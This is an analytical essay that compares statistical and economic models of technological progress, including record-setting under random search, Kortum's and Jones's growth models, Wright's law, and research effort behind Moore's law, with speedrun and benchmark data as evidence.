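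Suppose the latest record came at draw $N$. It still stands at a later draw $M$ if the best of all $M$ draws is among the first $N$, which has probability $N/M$. The record therefore has an even chance of falling by draw $2N$ and a one in ten chance of surviving past draw $10N$. So if the next record comes at draw $R$, $\ln(R/N)$ has an exponential distribution with an average of 1. Averaged on a log scale, the draw number rises by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, from one record to the next, and the gaps between records grow by about the same factor.

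Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, prove a precise version, in which the $i$th root of the draw number of the $i$th record converges to $e$. They also give an intuition. A record at the top 10 percent mark takes about ten draws to beat. The draw that beats it falls on average at the top 5 percent mark, so beating that one takes about twenty. This estimate gives a factor of 2 because it averages the percentile. Over a long series the factors multiply, so we need to average the logarithm of the percentile instead, which gives a factor of $e$.

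These results depend only on how the draws rank in quality. Stretching or squeezing the quality scale doesn't change which draws are records, so lognormal and Pareto distributions have the same waiting times.

The history of hardware doesn't fit random search at a constant rate. Between the end of the first year and the end of the fortieth, the laboratory should expect 3.7 new records, whatever the spread of its results. Intel's processors alone set more records than that in transistor count between 1971 and 2000. With a Pareto tail, improving by six orders of magnitude in so few records would take an $\alpha$ of about 0.27, and a typical record would beat the previous one by a factor of about 40. Computers would have improved in three or four jumps, with longer and longer waits between them.

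Random search at a constant rate can produce exponential growth in one mathematical case, though nothing in the history of computing looks like it. Since records arrive ever more slowly, each jump must be about $e$ times larger than the last on the log scale. This can happen if the chance of a draw exceeding $10^x$ falls only as $1/x$. If the current best were a thousand times better than the starting point, the next record would have an even chance of being more than a million times better than the starting point. Once the record reached a million, the next would have an even chance of exceeding $10^{12}$.

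### Speedruns and machine-learning benchmarks

Erdil and Sevilla compared the waiting-time result with two sets of records. The first comes from speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible under agreed rules. They started with the 100 most popular games on speedrun.com in October 2022 and kept every category with at least 50 world records, which left 25 categories and 1,731 records. The second set contains 1,552 improvements on the previous best result across 435 machine-learning benchmarks, with data through November 2021.

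In both sets, the gaps between records stayed constant or, at most, grew slowly and linearly. Erdil and Sevilla therefore rejected random sampling at a constant rate. They ran no formal statistical test because they thought looking at the series was enough.

For speedruns this is reasonable. If the total number of attempts grows by a factor of $e$ from one record to the next, the fiftieth record should arrive after about $e^{49}$ attempts, which is $2 \times 10^{21}$. If everyone on Earth attempted the game once a second, that would take about seven thousand years. Choosing games with at least 50 records does favor games whose records fell quickly, but selection can't explain a discrepancy this large. Even ten million attempts at one game should produce only about 17 records.

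The benchmark data are weaker evidence because the series are short. The longest has 14 successive best results, for which constant-rate sampling would need roughly 440,000 attempts. That number is implausible for most research benchmarks, but far less so than $10^{21}$. A constant rate of attempts is also an unlikely assumption, because machine learning grew during those years.

The sizes of the records are informative too. If the draws are independent and the spread is fixed, the size of the tenth record doesn't depend on whether the draws took a week or a century. So sizes reveal the spread, while waiting times reveal the rate of search. The chance of beating the $i$th record is typically about $e^{-i}$, and from this one can work out how much each record should add to log quality:

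- With a Pareto tail, every record adds the same amount on average.
- With a lognormal spread, the amount shrinks roughly as $i^{-0.5}$.
- With a uniform spread up to a ceiling, the amount shrinks by a factor of about $e$ each time.

Erdil and Sevilla fitted the sizes with a power law, $i^{\beta}$. For the first 50 records in each speedrunning category, the average $\beta$ was $-0.93$. For the benchmarks it was $-0.57$, with a 95 percent interval from $-0.69$ to $-0.46$. (They measured benchmark gains on the log of the odds of an error, since an error rate can't go above 100 percent.)

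The benchmark interval contains the lognormal value of $-0.5$. This only mildly supports a distributional model, because the series are too short to tell a power law from an exponential decline in the size of gains. Speedruns have a thinner tail than a lognormal. A $\beta$ of $-1$ also separates records that keep falling toward zero from records that level off at some lowest possible time, and the speedruns are too close to $-1$ to tell which is happening. Benchmarks with a $\beta$ near $-0.5$ showed no sign of leveling off in the data to 2021. Erdil and Sevilla still expected an eventual slowdown, since most benchmarks probably have some errors that no system can remove.

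Individual gains vary widely around these averages. In both data sets the log of the gain has a standard deviation of about 1, so the top of the 95 percent range is about 54 times the bottom. Independent draws from a Pareto tail would give a similar standard deviation, 1.3. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that about one improvement in fifty should be ten times larger than the recent ones.

### Which assumption failed

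The test rejects the joint assumption that attempts come at a constant rate, that they are independent of each other, and that the spread stays the same. It doesn't show which of the three is false.

The number of attempts could have grown as more people played, but no plausible number of players would make $10^{21}$ attempts. The economist Charles Jones gets numbers of that size by counting combinations of ideas instead of separate trials. If a player can use or leave out each of seventy tricks, there are about $10^{21}$ combinations. Erdil and Sevilla object that this makes the model too flexible. If a modeler can choose both the tail of the distribution and the rate of sampling, the model can fit any series of records, so a good fit explains very little.

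This is a fair criticism of many such models, but a modeler can address it by counting the attempts independently, for example from the number of designs a company simulated or algorithms researchers published. The rate is then no longer a free choice, so the sizes of the records constrain the tail of the distribution and their timing tests the model.

The attempts may instead have depended on one another. Speedrunners practice and copy the fastest known route, so a good run raises the quality of later ones. Yin and colleagues tested for this kind of dependence in runs of failures from three areas: 776,721 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, venture-funded startups, and terrorist attacks. If attempts were independent draws, the last failure before a success should be no better on average than the first. It was better in all three areas, although the evidence for startups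 was weak ($p = 0.06$). Repeated attempts by the same people or organizations therefore don't look like independent draws. Chip design probably looks even less like them, because each generation starts from the previous one.

Or the spread itself may have changed. A few of the speedrunning series switch abruptly from slow to fast progress, possibly because players found a technique that opened up new routes, as the move from gears to electronics opened up new designs for calculating machines.

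None of these failures is evidence of feedback in the strict sense. Video game world records kept falling at a steady pace, even though setting a record doesn't give the next player a faster console. So a technology that improves faster than constant-rate search allows isn't necessarily helping to improve itself.

### Versions of the explanation on blogs and forums

Hanson's *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* doesn't list a wide spread of quality among its possible causes. Others have proposed related ideas, and the results above help show which of them work and which are incomplete.

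The most careful treatment is a pair of posts by Owen Cotton-Barratt on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He imagines a field with many separate problems, whose difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude and have little to do with how useful the solutions are. Each order of magnitude of difficulty then contains about the same number of problems, and so about the same total benefit, but takes ten times the resources of the one before. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each doubling of the total resources used adds about the same benefit, so benefits grow with the logarithm of resources.

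The result doesn't depend much on how well researchers choose problems. Cotton-Barratt also considered researchers who know nothing about how hard each problem is and work on all of them at once. In a field of 100 equally useful problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, strictly logarithmic returns would mean that the return on extra resources falls to a fifth as total resources rise from 200 to 1,000 units. When researchers work on every problem at once, it falls to about a quarter.

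This is a log-scale explanation, but by itself it gives the same result as a Pareto tail. If each solution multiplies quality by a similar factor, log quality rises with the logarithm of total resources, so at constant effort quality grows as a power law in time. Cotton-Barratt doesn't claim that this alone produces exponential growth. In his companion post on Moore's law, he gets an exponential by also assuming that gains multiply, that the resources spent on learning are proportional to production, and that semiconductor production grows exponentially.

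He compares chips with medicine, where the number of new drugs approved in the US each year has stayed roughly constant while research spending has grown exponentially. On his account, the two are the same process, although people usually regard Moore's law as a triumph and drug development as a disappointment. He says they look different because a new approval adds to a count and a chip improvement multiplies performance. But his explanation depends heavily on the exponential growth in production, and production may have grown partly because chips got better, which would be feedback in the wide sense.

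A 2011 thread on the forum LessWrong, *Why are certain trends so precisely exponential?*, is much looser. In it, orthonormal (2011) asks why Moore's law and US economic output have kept so close to a straight line on a log plot despite wars, depressions and changes in technology. The commenter AlanCrowe answers that physics leaves a lot of room for smaller components, and that cautious engineers use it up by improving on the previous record by 20 or 50 percent at a time. Steam engines, bridges and ships grew in the same way.

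This explains why gains are percentages, but not why they come at regular intervals. If engineers found each step by independent draws at a constant rate, the intervals would grow by a factor of about $e$ each time. AlanCrowe's engineers instead modify the current best design, and the trend is exponential only if a further 20 percent gain stays about equally hard to find. He admits in the same comment that his observations don't lead to a prediction of steady growth.

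Another commenter in the thread, Pavitra, argues that if growth depends on the current level, as in a feedback loop, a shock should have a permanent effect, because all later growth builds on the new level. Yet US output returned to its old trend after the Great Depression. The same check applies to models of computing.

If draws are independent, shocks don't last. The typical best depends only on the spread and the number of draws so far, so a lucky early record is followed by a longer wait for the next one, and the curve returns to its typical path. But the forecast errors that Farmer and Lafond measured grew with the horizon roughly as they would if shocks lasted. This counts against independent draws, but it doesn't show that feedback is the cause, because shocks also last when engineers start each new design from the current best one.

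## Allow the number of attempts to grow

Progress from random search at a constant rate slows because each record is harder to beat than the last. A laboratory can keep up the pace by making more attempts each year. If the distribution of design quality has a Pareto tail, exponential growth in attempts is just enough to make the best design's quality grow exponentially, even though no design helps anyone find the next.

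Let $N$ now be the total number of draws made so far, and let it grow at rate $g$, so that $N = N_0 e^{gt}$. With a Pareto tail the best of $N$ draws has $\ln Q = (\ln N)/\alpha$, so

$$\ln Q(t) = \frac{\ln N_0}{\alpha} + \frac{g}{\alpha}\,t.$$

This is a straight line on a log plot, with slope $g/\alpha$. If the number of draws grows 10 percent a year, quality grows 5 percent a year when $\alpha$ is 2 and 20 percent a year when $\alpha$ is 0.5.

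Counting records gives the same answer. Researchers make $gN$ draws a year, and each has about one chance in $N$ of being a record, so they set $g$ records a year on average. Each record adds $1/\alpha$ to $\ln Q$ on average, so $\ln Q$ rises by $g/\alpha$ a year.

### Kortum's model of research and patents

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) uses this mechanism to explain three trends in the US economy. Research employment had risen sharply over forty years, yet the number of patents stayed roughly constant and productivity grew at a steady rate. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. These trends were a puzzle for growth models in which inventions are proportional to the number of researchers, because under those models patents and productivity growth should both have risen.

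The working-paper version, Kortum (1994), *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, sets out the steps. The economy makes many products. Each researcher has ideas at a fixed average rate, and each idea concerns a random product and has a quality drawn from a fixed distribution. An inventor can patent an idea only if it beats every earlier idea for that product. If research grows at rate $n$, the stock of past ideas eventually grows at rate $n$ too, so each product gets $n$ patents a year on average. Patenting therefore stays constant while research grows, and this holds for any continuous distribution of quality.

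Steady productivity growth requires the Pareto tail. If patents arrive at a constant rate, the average patent has to be the same percentage improvement however good the current technology already is. Suppose the current best has quality $x$. The chance that a draw which beats it is at least $y$ times as good is $S(xy)/S(x)$, where $S$ is the chance of exceeding a given quality. For this not to depend on $x$, we need

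$$S(xy) = S(x)\,S(y),$$

with quality measured in multiples of the worst design. Multiplying qualities must multiply their probabilities, and the only continuous distributions that do this have $S(q) = q^{-\alpha}$.

Research grows in the model because the population grows. Better technology never makes researchers faster. Good ideas get harder to find, but a patent is worth more in a larger economy. These two effects cancel, so the share of people who choose research stays constant.

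The model accounts for the direction of all three trends, but the 1994 version didn't fit the amounts well. When Kortum matched it to the growth of research and productivity, at moderate discount rates it predicted more research than the US did. He could match the amount of research by using econometric estimates of how productivity responds to research, but then industrial research explained only 10 to 20 percent of productivity growth. He also chose the Pareto tail because steady growth requires it, so steady growth isn't independent evidence that the tail is Pareto.

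### What a lognormal spread would require

With a lognormal spread, exponential growth in the number of draws isn't enough. The best of $N$ draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ above the median on the log scale. For $\ln Q$ to rise by $\gamma$ a year, starting from the median, we need

$$\gamma t = \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln N = \frac{\gamma^2 t^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The growth rate of $N$ is the derivative of $\ln N$, which is $\gamma^2 t/\sigma^2$. It rises in proportion to time, so the number of draws has to grow faster than exponentially.

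Suppose that $\sigma$ is one order of magnitude and quality doubles every two years. If we use exact values for the normal distribution, the total number of draws has to be growing by about 34 percent a year after ten years, 64 percent after twenty and 150 percent after forty, and no industry expands its research that fast for long.

Over a limited range, a very wide lognormal can resemble a Pareto tail. With a $\sigma$ of about nine orders of magnitude and 30,000 draws already made, a 25-fold rise in draws would be enough to produce 43 years of doubling every two years. But one design in six would then be more than a billion times better than the median, which is hard to believe for chips.

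### Jones's recipes

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) gets exponential growth from much thinner tails by letting the number of draws grow very rapidly. It treats an idea as a recipe that either includes or leaves out each of $I$ ingredients, so there are $2^I$ possible recipes. Each recipe's quality is an independent draw. Researchers add ingredients and learn the quality of every new recipe, and the economy uses the best recipe found so far.

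The simplest case is an exponential distribution, in which the chance of exceeding $q$ is $e^{-\theta q}$. The best of $N$ draws is about $(\ln N)/\theta$, and with $N = 2^I$ this becomes

$$Q \approx \frac{I \ln 2}{\theta}.$$

So doubling the number of ingredients doubles the quality of the best recipe. If ingredients grow exponentially, quality grows at the same rate.

Jones also works out which distributions behave this way. Let $\eta(q)$ be the percentage by which the chance of beating $q$ falls when $q$ rises by one percent. For a Pareto tail, $\eta$ is the constant $\alpha$. For a continuous distribution with no upper limit, exponentially growing ingredients give steady exponential growth in quality if and only if $\eta(q)$ eventually grows in proportion to $q^a$ for some positive $a$. Quality then grows at the growth rate of ingredients divided by $a$, which is 1 for the exponential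 distribution and 2 for the normal distribution.

The lognormal fails this condition because its $\eta$ grows only as $\ln q$. Its tail is too thick for so many draws, which makes growth accelerate without limit. Other distributions fail because their tails are too thin.

| Spread of quality | Total draws needed for steady exponential growth | Result if ingredients grow exponentially |
|---|---|---|
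| Pareto | Exponential growth | Faster than exponential |
| Lognormal | $e^{(ct)^2}$, for a constant $c$ | Faster than exponential |
| Exponential | Exponential growth in $\ln N$ | Exponential, at the rate of ingredients |
| Normal | Exponential growth in $\ln N$ | Exponential, at half the rate of ingredients |
| Gompertz (used for human lifespans) | Exponential growth in $\ln \ln N$ | Linear |

For chip quality to grow 35 percent a year, the number of ingredients has to grow 35 percent a year with an exponential distribution and 70 percent with a normal one. Research effort on chips has grown only about 7 percent a year. Jones's model can account for the difference because it lets the ingredients that researchers already understand make new ones easier to add. If new ingredients per year are proportional to $E \times I^{\varphi}$, where $E$ is research effort and $I$ is the number of ingredients,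 then ingredients grow $1/(1-\varphi)$ times as fast as effort. Nobody has measured $\varphi$ for chips, but to match their growth it would have to be about 0.8 with the exponential distribution and 0.9 with the normal.

Two of the model's assumptions are harder to accept. One is that researchers can evaluate $2^I$ recipes at all. Jones replies that they can dismiss most bad ones instantly, and quotes the economist George Akerlof's remark that most combinations are "like chicken ice cream". He compares this with chess grandmasters, who often find the best move after examining only a tiny fraction of the possible lines of play. In a simple version of his model, the number of recipes that beat the existing best grows only as fast as the number of researchers, so each researcher has a constant number of serious candidates to study.

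This answer is reasonable, but dismissing a recipe at a glance requires knowing something about it in advance, and a random draw doesn't provide that. The other assumption is that recipes with nearly the same ingredients have unrelated qualities, but two processors that differ in one circuit usually perform about the same. Jones leaves correlated recipes for later work and expects his result to hold if the correlation fades quickly.

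Jones's main evidence against a Pareto tail comes from patents. With a Pareto tail, a typical new idea is a large percentage improvement, so a constant flow of ideas gives constant growth, whereas with a thin tail each idea is a small improvement and the flow has to grow exponentially to keep growth constant. The number of patents granted each year no longer looks constant. The US granted 390,000 in 2019, 186,000 of them to US inventors, and Jones calculates that under Kortum's model the rise would have meant an eightfold increase in economic growth.

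Changes in patent law could explain part of this, so he also counts breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones. Their number rose more than 20-fold over the twentieth century, and in computers and electronics it grew 9.1 percent a year from 1950 to 2002. This favors thin tails somewhat. But the total across all fields was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002, and economic growth did not follow a similar pattern. A patent also isn't necessarily a record on any one measure of performance.

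### Can a search model fit anything?

The objection from Erdil and Sevilla, that such a model can fit any series of records, is easy to prove. Take any rising curve $Q(t)$ and any spread that has no upper limit. Then set the number of draws to

$$N(t) = \frac{1}{S(Q(t))}.$$

The typical best design now follows the curve exactly. A modeler who is free to choose $N(t)$ can get an equally exact fit to a straight line on a log plot, a curve that bends upward, or one that stays flat for a decade and then rises again.

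Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies quality by about 3 million. With a Pareto tail, this takes an 18-fold rise in the number of draws if $\alpha$ is 0.2, and a 3-million-fold rise if $\alpha$ is 1. With an exponential distribution, if the starting design was the best of about three draws, the final number of draws has more than a million digits. All three models produce the same curve, so we can't tell from the curve which is right.

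An independent count of attempts, such as the number of chip designs that companies sent for test manufacture, would remove this freedom. The modeler could use $S(Q) = 1/N$ to estimate the tail from the early years, and then predict the later ones. Data on rejected designs would provide a separate estimate of the spread.

Research spending is a weaker substitute for the number of attempts because it measures their cost. If better computers let each engineer simulate more designs, attempts grow faster than spending. This is feedback in the strict sense, but someone using a model that counts only money or people would mistakenly attribute its effect to the shape of the distribution's tail.

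The number of records provides a further test, because multiplying the number of independent draws by $k$ should produce roughly $\ln k$ new records, whatever the shape of the distribution's tail.

### Production as a count of attempts

Many studies of technology use the number of units produced instead of counting attempts. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for airplanes in 1936, holds that unit cost $c$ falls as a power of cumulative production $x$:

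$$c = Bx^{-w}.$$

The usual interpretation is that people learn by making things. Devendra Sahal pointed out that if production also grows exponentially, $x = Ae^{gt}$, then

$$c = BA^{-w}e^{-wgt},$$

so cost falls exponentially in time at rate $m = wg$. A cost reduction of 20 percent per doubling of output corresponds to a $w$ of 0.32. If cumulative production grows 10 percent a year, cost falls about 3 percent a year.

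The algebra is the same as in the Pareto model. In both, a power law turns exponential growth of one quantity into slower or faster exponential growth of another. If each unit made is one draw, then $w = 1/\alpha$ and quality is the inverse of cost.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested Sahal's formula on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the fitted values of $w$ clustered tightly around $m/g$. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) studied 28 kinds of technology and found that the relation also holds when patents replace production and, for integrated circuits, when revenue does.

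If several quantities grow exponentially together, quality is a power law in each of them, including any that have no effect on it. These power laws therefore don't show that patents, revenue and production each cause progress.

Falling costs can also cause production to grow, rather than the reverse. Suppose that costs fall at rate $m$ for some unrelated reason, and that buyers take $e$ percent more units for each one percent fall in price. Production then grows at rate $em$, and the data follow Wright's law with $w = 1/e$, even though nobody learned anything from making the product. Technologies whose production fell for a long time would help separate these explanations, but Nagy and colleagues note that their database contains few large declines.

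### Research effort behind Moore's law

Research effort is closer than production to the quantity used in a search model. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort on chips rose 18-fold over 43 years, which is 6.7 percent a year, since $\ln 18 = 2.89$. They report 6.8 percent, which corresponds to a rise of slightly more than 18-fold. The American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020) gives the same figures for the version published that year.

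Their other estimates vary mostly because they count different research. Chip companies also work on other products, so the narrowest measure weights each company's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. For Intel that share fell from 75 percent around 1970 to 8 percent in 2010. For output, they assume steady growth of 35 percent a year instead of measuring it year by year.

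They summarize the results with an equation in which growth is proportional to effort but gets harder as quality rises:

$$\frac{d \ln Q}{dt} = aQ^{-\beta}E.$$

The Pareto model gives the same result. If each unit of effort makes one draw, $\ln Q$ grows at $E/(\alpha N)$ a year, and $N = Q^{\alpha}$, so $\beta$ equals $\alpha$. The estimated $\beta$ for chips is 0.2, because effort grew about a fifth as fast as quality. For the US economy as a whole, it is more than 3. For a given amount of progress, then, ideas for chips have become harder to find by an unusually small amount. Research productivity for chips has fallen steeply only because chips have improved so much.

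If $\alpha$ is taken literally as the tail exponent of the distribution of design quality, a value of 0.2 implies an extremely heavy tail. A design ten times better than another would be only about 36 percent rarer, and one a million times better would still be about a fifteenth as common. The average quality of a single draw would be infinite, which Kortum rules out by assuming that $1/\alpha$ is below 1. For chips, it is about 5.

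### One jump of 170-fold every fifteen years

The Pareto model with growing effort matches the slope of Moore's law because we used that slope to find $\alpha$. It can still fail to match the trend's smoothness. Suppose that all chip designers draw from a single pool of complete designs, and that the number of draws grows at the same rate as research effort.

1. Draws rise 18-fold, so the number of new records to expect is $\ln 18 = 2.9$.
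2. Over 43 years, this is one record about every 15 years.
3. Doubling every two years for 43 years raises $\ln Q$ by $43 \times (\ln 2)/2 = 14.9$.
4. Each record therefore has to add $14.9/2.9 = 5.2$ to $\ln Q$ on average, which is a jump of about 170-fold.

The single-pool model predicts about two new records for transistor count among Intel's main processors in the 29 years from the 4004 in 1971 to the Pentium 4 in 2000. Those processors set at least ten, and none was a tenfold jump. Under the model, the chance of ten or more records is less than one in 20,000.

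The sizes of the jumps would also have varied wildly. With this tail, one record in 18 would be a larger improvement than all the progress from 1971 to 2014 put together. Other measures of effort from Bloom and colleagues change the numbers without rescuing the model:

| Rise in research effort, 1971–2014 | Average time between records | Average jump |
|---|---|---|
| 8-fold (narrowest industry measure) | 21 years | 1,300-fold |
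| 18-fold (main estimate) | 15 years | 170-fold |
| 26-fold (broadest industry measure) | 13 years | 97-fold |
| 347-fold (Intel alone) | 7 years | 13-fold |

The Intel row is the most favorable but the least relevant. Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so most of the 347-fold rise comes from one company growing from almost nothing.

Total draws may have grown faster than effort at first, when there was little past research to add to, but this also makes little difference. If the search had begun from nothing in 1960, total draws would have risen about 34-fold between 1971 and 2014. That gives 3.5 records, or a jump of about 70-fold every 12 years.

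A company might find an enormous improvement and release it in small steps. This is somewhat plausible, since an article in Communications of the ACM describes Moore's law as a target that chip companies worked to meet to sustain their markets. But the companies would have needed a hidden stock of designs already decades ahead, and every rival would have had to hold back too. A company also can't release an improvement before finding it, and in this model one wait in eight is longer than thirty years.

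The tail can't be the model's only problem, because step 1 doesn't use it. Draws may also have grown much faster than effort. Ten records in 29 years would require draws to grow by about 41 percent a year, so by 2014 each unit of effort would have produced about 150,000 times as many draws as in 1971. Computers did become fast enough to simulate that many more designs, so strict feedback could repair the model. Jones's recipes could repair it without feedback, because with recipes the number of records grows in proportion to the number of ingredients. It would also help if engineers searched the many parts of a chip separately, because many small gains add up to a smooth curve.

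### Where the growing effort comes from

Even if the search itself involves no feedback, its funding might. In Kortum's model, the number of researchers grows because the population grows, not because technology improves. Population growth can explain only a small part of the rise in chip research, since the world's population grew about 1.5 percent a year between 1971 and 2014, while research effort on chips grew 6.7 percent. Bloom and colleagues suggest that because computers have so many uses, demand for better chips grew fast enough that companies kept expanding research even as it became less productive. If better chips themselves created that demand, there was feedback through revenue.

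A small extension of the model shows how much is at stake. Let effort grow at rate $n$ for outside reasons, and let it also rise by $\theta$ percent for each one percent rise in quality. Effort then grows at $n + \theta g_Q$, where $g_Q$ is the growth rate of quality. Since quality grows at $1/\alpha$ times the rate of effort,

$$g_Q = \frac{n}{\alpha - \theta}.$$

This relies only on the equation that Bloom and colleagues fitted, so it doesn't depend on the single pool. Three divisions of the 6.7 percent fit the data equally well:

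- If all of it came from outside, $\theta$ is zero and there is no feedback. The trend would have been the same if better chips had earned nobody an extra dollar.
- If outside growth only kept pace with population, at 1.5 percent, $\theta$ is about 0.15. Without the revenue loop, quality would have grown 8 percent a year and doubled every nine years instead of every two.
- If none came from outside, $\theta$ has to equal $\alpha$ exactly, at about 0.19. This is the knife-edge again.

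In the earlier notation, $\varepsilon = 1 - \alpha + \theta$, which gives 0.81, 0.96 and 1 in the three cases. The middle case combines a strong loop with steady exponential growth and needs no exact coincidence. Outside growth sustains the trend, and the loop multiplies it by about four and a half.

The value of $\theta$ depends mostly on how buyers respond to price. Suppose companies spend a fixed share of revenue on research, and the price of a given amount of computing falls in proportion to $1/Q$. If buyers purchase $e$ percent more computing for each one percent fall in price, revenue rises as $Q^{e-1}$, so $\theta = e - 1$. An $e$ of 1.15 is enough for the middle case, while an $e$ of 1 gives no feedback. A fairly small error in measuring demand could therefore determine whether revenue feedback appears to explain most of the growth or none of it.

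Simply comparing spending with quality doesn't give $e$ either. In Epoch AI's data on AI chips for 2023 to 2025, spending rose 16-fold and performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. If cheaper computing had caused the entire rise in spending, $\theta$ would be about 3, far above the level at which growth explodes. But much of the rise surely happened because AI models had become more useful, and that is difficult to separate from the effect of better chips, which helped to train the models.

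## Replace independent draws with successive improvements

Engineers seldom design a processor from scratch. They change the best existing one and keep the change if it helps. In a model of successive improvement, each attempt modifies the current best design, so gains multiply. Such a model can produce exponential growth without feedback or a rise in the number of attempts, but only if gains never get harder to find.

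### The constant-step model

Suppose that researchers make $a$ attempts a year, that each succeeds with probability $s$, and that a success adds $b$ to $\ln Q$ on average. If all three numbers stay constant, then on average

$$\ln Q(t) = \ln Q_0 + a s b\,t,$$

which is a straight line on a log plot. With 70 attempts a year, a one in ten chance of success and gains of 5 percent, the laboratory makes about seven gains a year. Seven gains of 5 percent multiply to 1.41, so quality grows 41 percent a year and doubles every two years. The slope doesn't depend on $Q$, so there is no feedback.

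Successes arrive at random, so $\ln Q$ follows a random walk with drift, as in Farmer and Lafond's forecasts. The average step can't be larger than the yearly variance divided by the drift. For transistors this ratio is $0.24^2/0.50 = 0.115$, so the average gain is at most 12 percent and gains arrive at least four times a year. Good years tend to follow good years, and allowing for this roughly doubles the maximum average gain and halves the minimum number of gains per year.

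An invented design with 100 yes-or-no choices allows a comparison between this and independent draws. Each right choice raises quality by 15 percent, whatever the other choices are, so the best design is about a million times better than the worst. A random design gets about half of the choices right. A laboratory that tries 1,000 complete designs at random typically finds one with about 65 right choices, which is eight times better than the median. With a million designs, it finds one with about 74, which is still less than 30 times better than the median. It would need about $10^{30}$ designs to find the best one, which is 1,100 times better than the median.

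If the laboratory instead starts from an ordinary design, flips one choice at a time, and keeps the flips that help, it reaches the best design in about 450 attempts, even if it picks choices at random and forgets which ones it has tried. If it tries each choice exactly once, it needs only 100 attempts. About half of those succeed, at an even rate, so log quality rises in a straight line until every choice has been tried.

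The spread of quality is the same in all of these searches. Flipping one choice at a time works so much better because the choices don't interact, which lets the laboratory keep every earlier gain. The line is straight because the untried changes are as promising as the ones already tried. If the laboratory tried the best-looking changes first, progress would slow.

The same distinction arises in sport. Krug's *Records in a changing world* reviews two explanations of why Olympic records fall so often. One is that more athletes compete, but if the number of competitors grows 8 percent from one Games to the next, each event should produce a record at only about 7 percent of Games, which is too few. The other is that athletes improve by a constant amount each time, which also gives a steady rate of records and doesn't require more competitors. Successive improvement has the same effect on designs,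 since each attempt starts from a better one. This doesn't explain why the improvement should be constant.

### Why gains come as percentages

Improvements in computing are naturally percentages. A change that removes a tenth of a program's steps makes it 11 percent faster on an old computer or a new one. Hardware is similar. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* estimates that computations per second per unit of volume vary as $s^{-3}$, where $s$ is the size of the features on a chip. Smaller circuits switch faster, and more of them fit in the same area. Shrinking the features by 10 percent therefore raises performance by 37 percent, whatever size they were before.

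Other technologies get less from the same proportional change. Doubling a blast furnace's capacity raises its cost by about 60 percent, so capacity per dollar rises only 25 percent. This helps explain why chips improve faster than furnaces, but not why either should improve at a steady rate.

Vepstas tries to get from multiplying gains to Moore's law in *Why is Moore's Law Exponential?*, using the formula

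$$e^x = \lim_{n \to \infty}\left(1 + \frac{x}{n}\right)^n.$$

If engineers make many small gains that add up to $x$, quality rises by a factor of about $e^x$. The formula is correct, but quality grows exponentially over time only if $x$ rises by the same amount each year, and he gives no reason why it should.

His own example is evidence against this, because he writes that the area of a processor chip grows 5, 10 or 20 percent a year, but also that this growth is more or less linear, so the percentages must shrink. Suppose that quality is the product of 12 factors, and that each rises every year by 3 percent of its starting value. Quality grows 43 percent in the first year but only 18 percent in the fortieth. Over forty years it rises 13,000-fold, compared with 1.4 million-fold if it had kept growing at the initial rate. Multiplication makes the early growth fast, but engineers need new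 factors, or larger gains in the old ones, to sustain that rate.

### Equal steps at equal cost

A million-fold improvement takes 145 steps of 10 percent. In the constant-step model, the last step is no harder than the first, even though it adds about 900,000 times as much performance in absolute terms. The model therefore requires that improvements of the same percentage size be physically and mathematically possible throughout this range, and that researchers be able to find each one with the same effort.

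A small departure from this makes a large difference. Let $r$ be the initial number of steps a year, and suppose that each success makes the next one harder by a fraction $\delta$. The number of steps after $t$ years is then

$$n(t) = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln(1 + \delta r t).$$

Log quality is proportional to $n$, so quality now grows as a power law instead of exponentially. If the laboratory starts at a pace that would complete all 145 steps in forty years, and $\delta$ is only 1 percent, it completes about 90 steps in that time. Quality rises about 5,000-fold instead of a million-fold.

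Many economic growth models assume constant steps, where each idea raises productivity by a constant percentage and a constant number of researchers produces a constant flow of ideas. Bloom and colleagues treated this as the null hypothesis and rejected it for chips. Chip density rose by about 156 steps of 10 percent between 1971 and 2014, and each step took about 1.9 percent more effort than the one before, which compounds to the 18-fold rise in effort.

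The constant-step model fails even after allowing for duplicated research. Extra researchers may partly repeat one another's work, so doubling their number may not double the number of ideas. But even if the flow of ideas grew only as effort to the power of three quarters, effective effort would still have risen about ninefold. The steps could have stayed equally hard only if the extra researchers had contributed nothing.

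The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight AI chips, also provides some direct evidence on the size of steps. In the early records listed in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), nine improvements cut the time from 45 minutes to 7.8. Each increased speed by 5 to 47 percent, with an average of about 21 percent. Later gains were much smaller. According to *Aster* (2026), an AI system of that name cut the record from 96.8 seconds to 95.2, a gain of less than 2 percent, and about a dozen gains of that size would equal one average early gain.

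These small gains can also take many runs. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a version of the contest in which competitors can change the training method but not the rest of the program. Two AI agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks, and the record fell 2 percent, from 2,990 training steps to 2,930. Nobody counted the attempts behind the early records, so we can't say how much the number of attempts per gain has risen, but the improvements clearly aren't equal in size.

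### Designs with interacting parts

The 100 choices in the toy design didn't affect one another. In a real machine, a faster part may run hotter and force changes in its neighbors. James McNerney, Doyne Farmer, Sid Redner and Jessika Trancik model this in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*. Their design has $n$ parts, its cost is the sum of the parts' costs, and changing one part affects $d$ parts, including itself. Each attempt has four steps:

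1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find the cluster of $d$ parts whose costs depend on it.
3. Draw a new cost for every part in the cluster from a fixed distribution.
4. Keep all the new costs if their sum is lower than the old sum, and otherwise reject them all.

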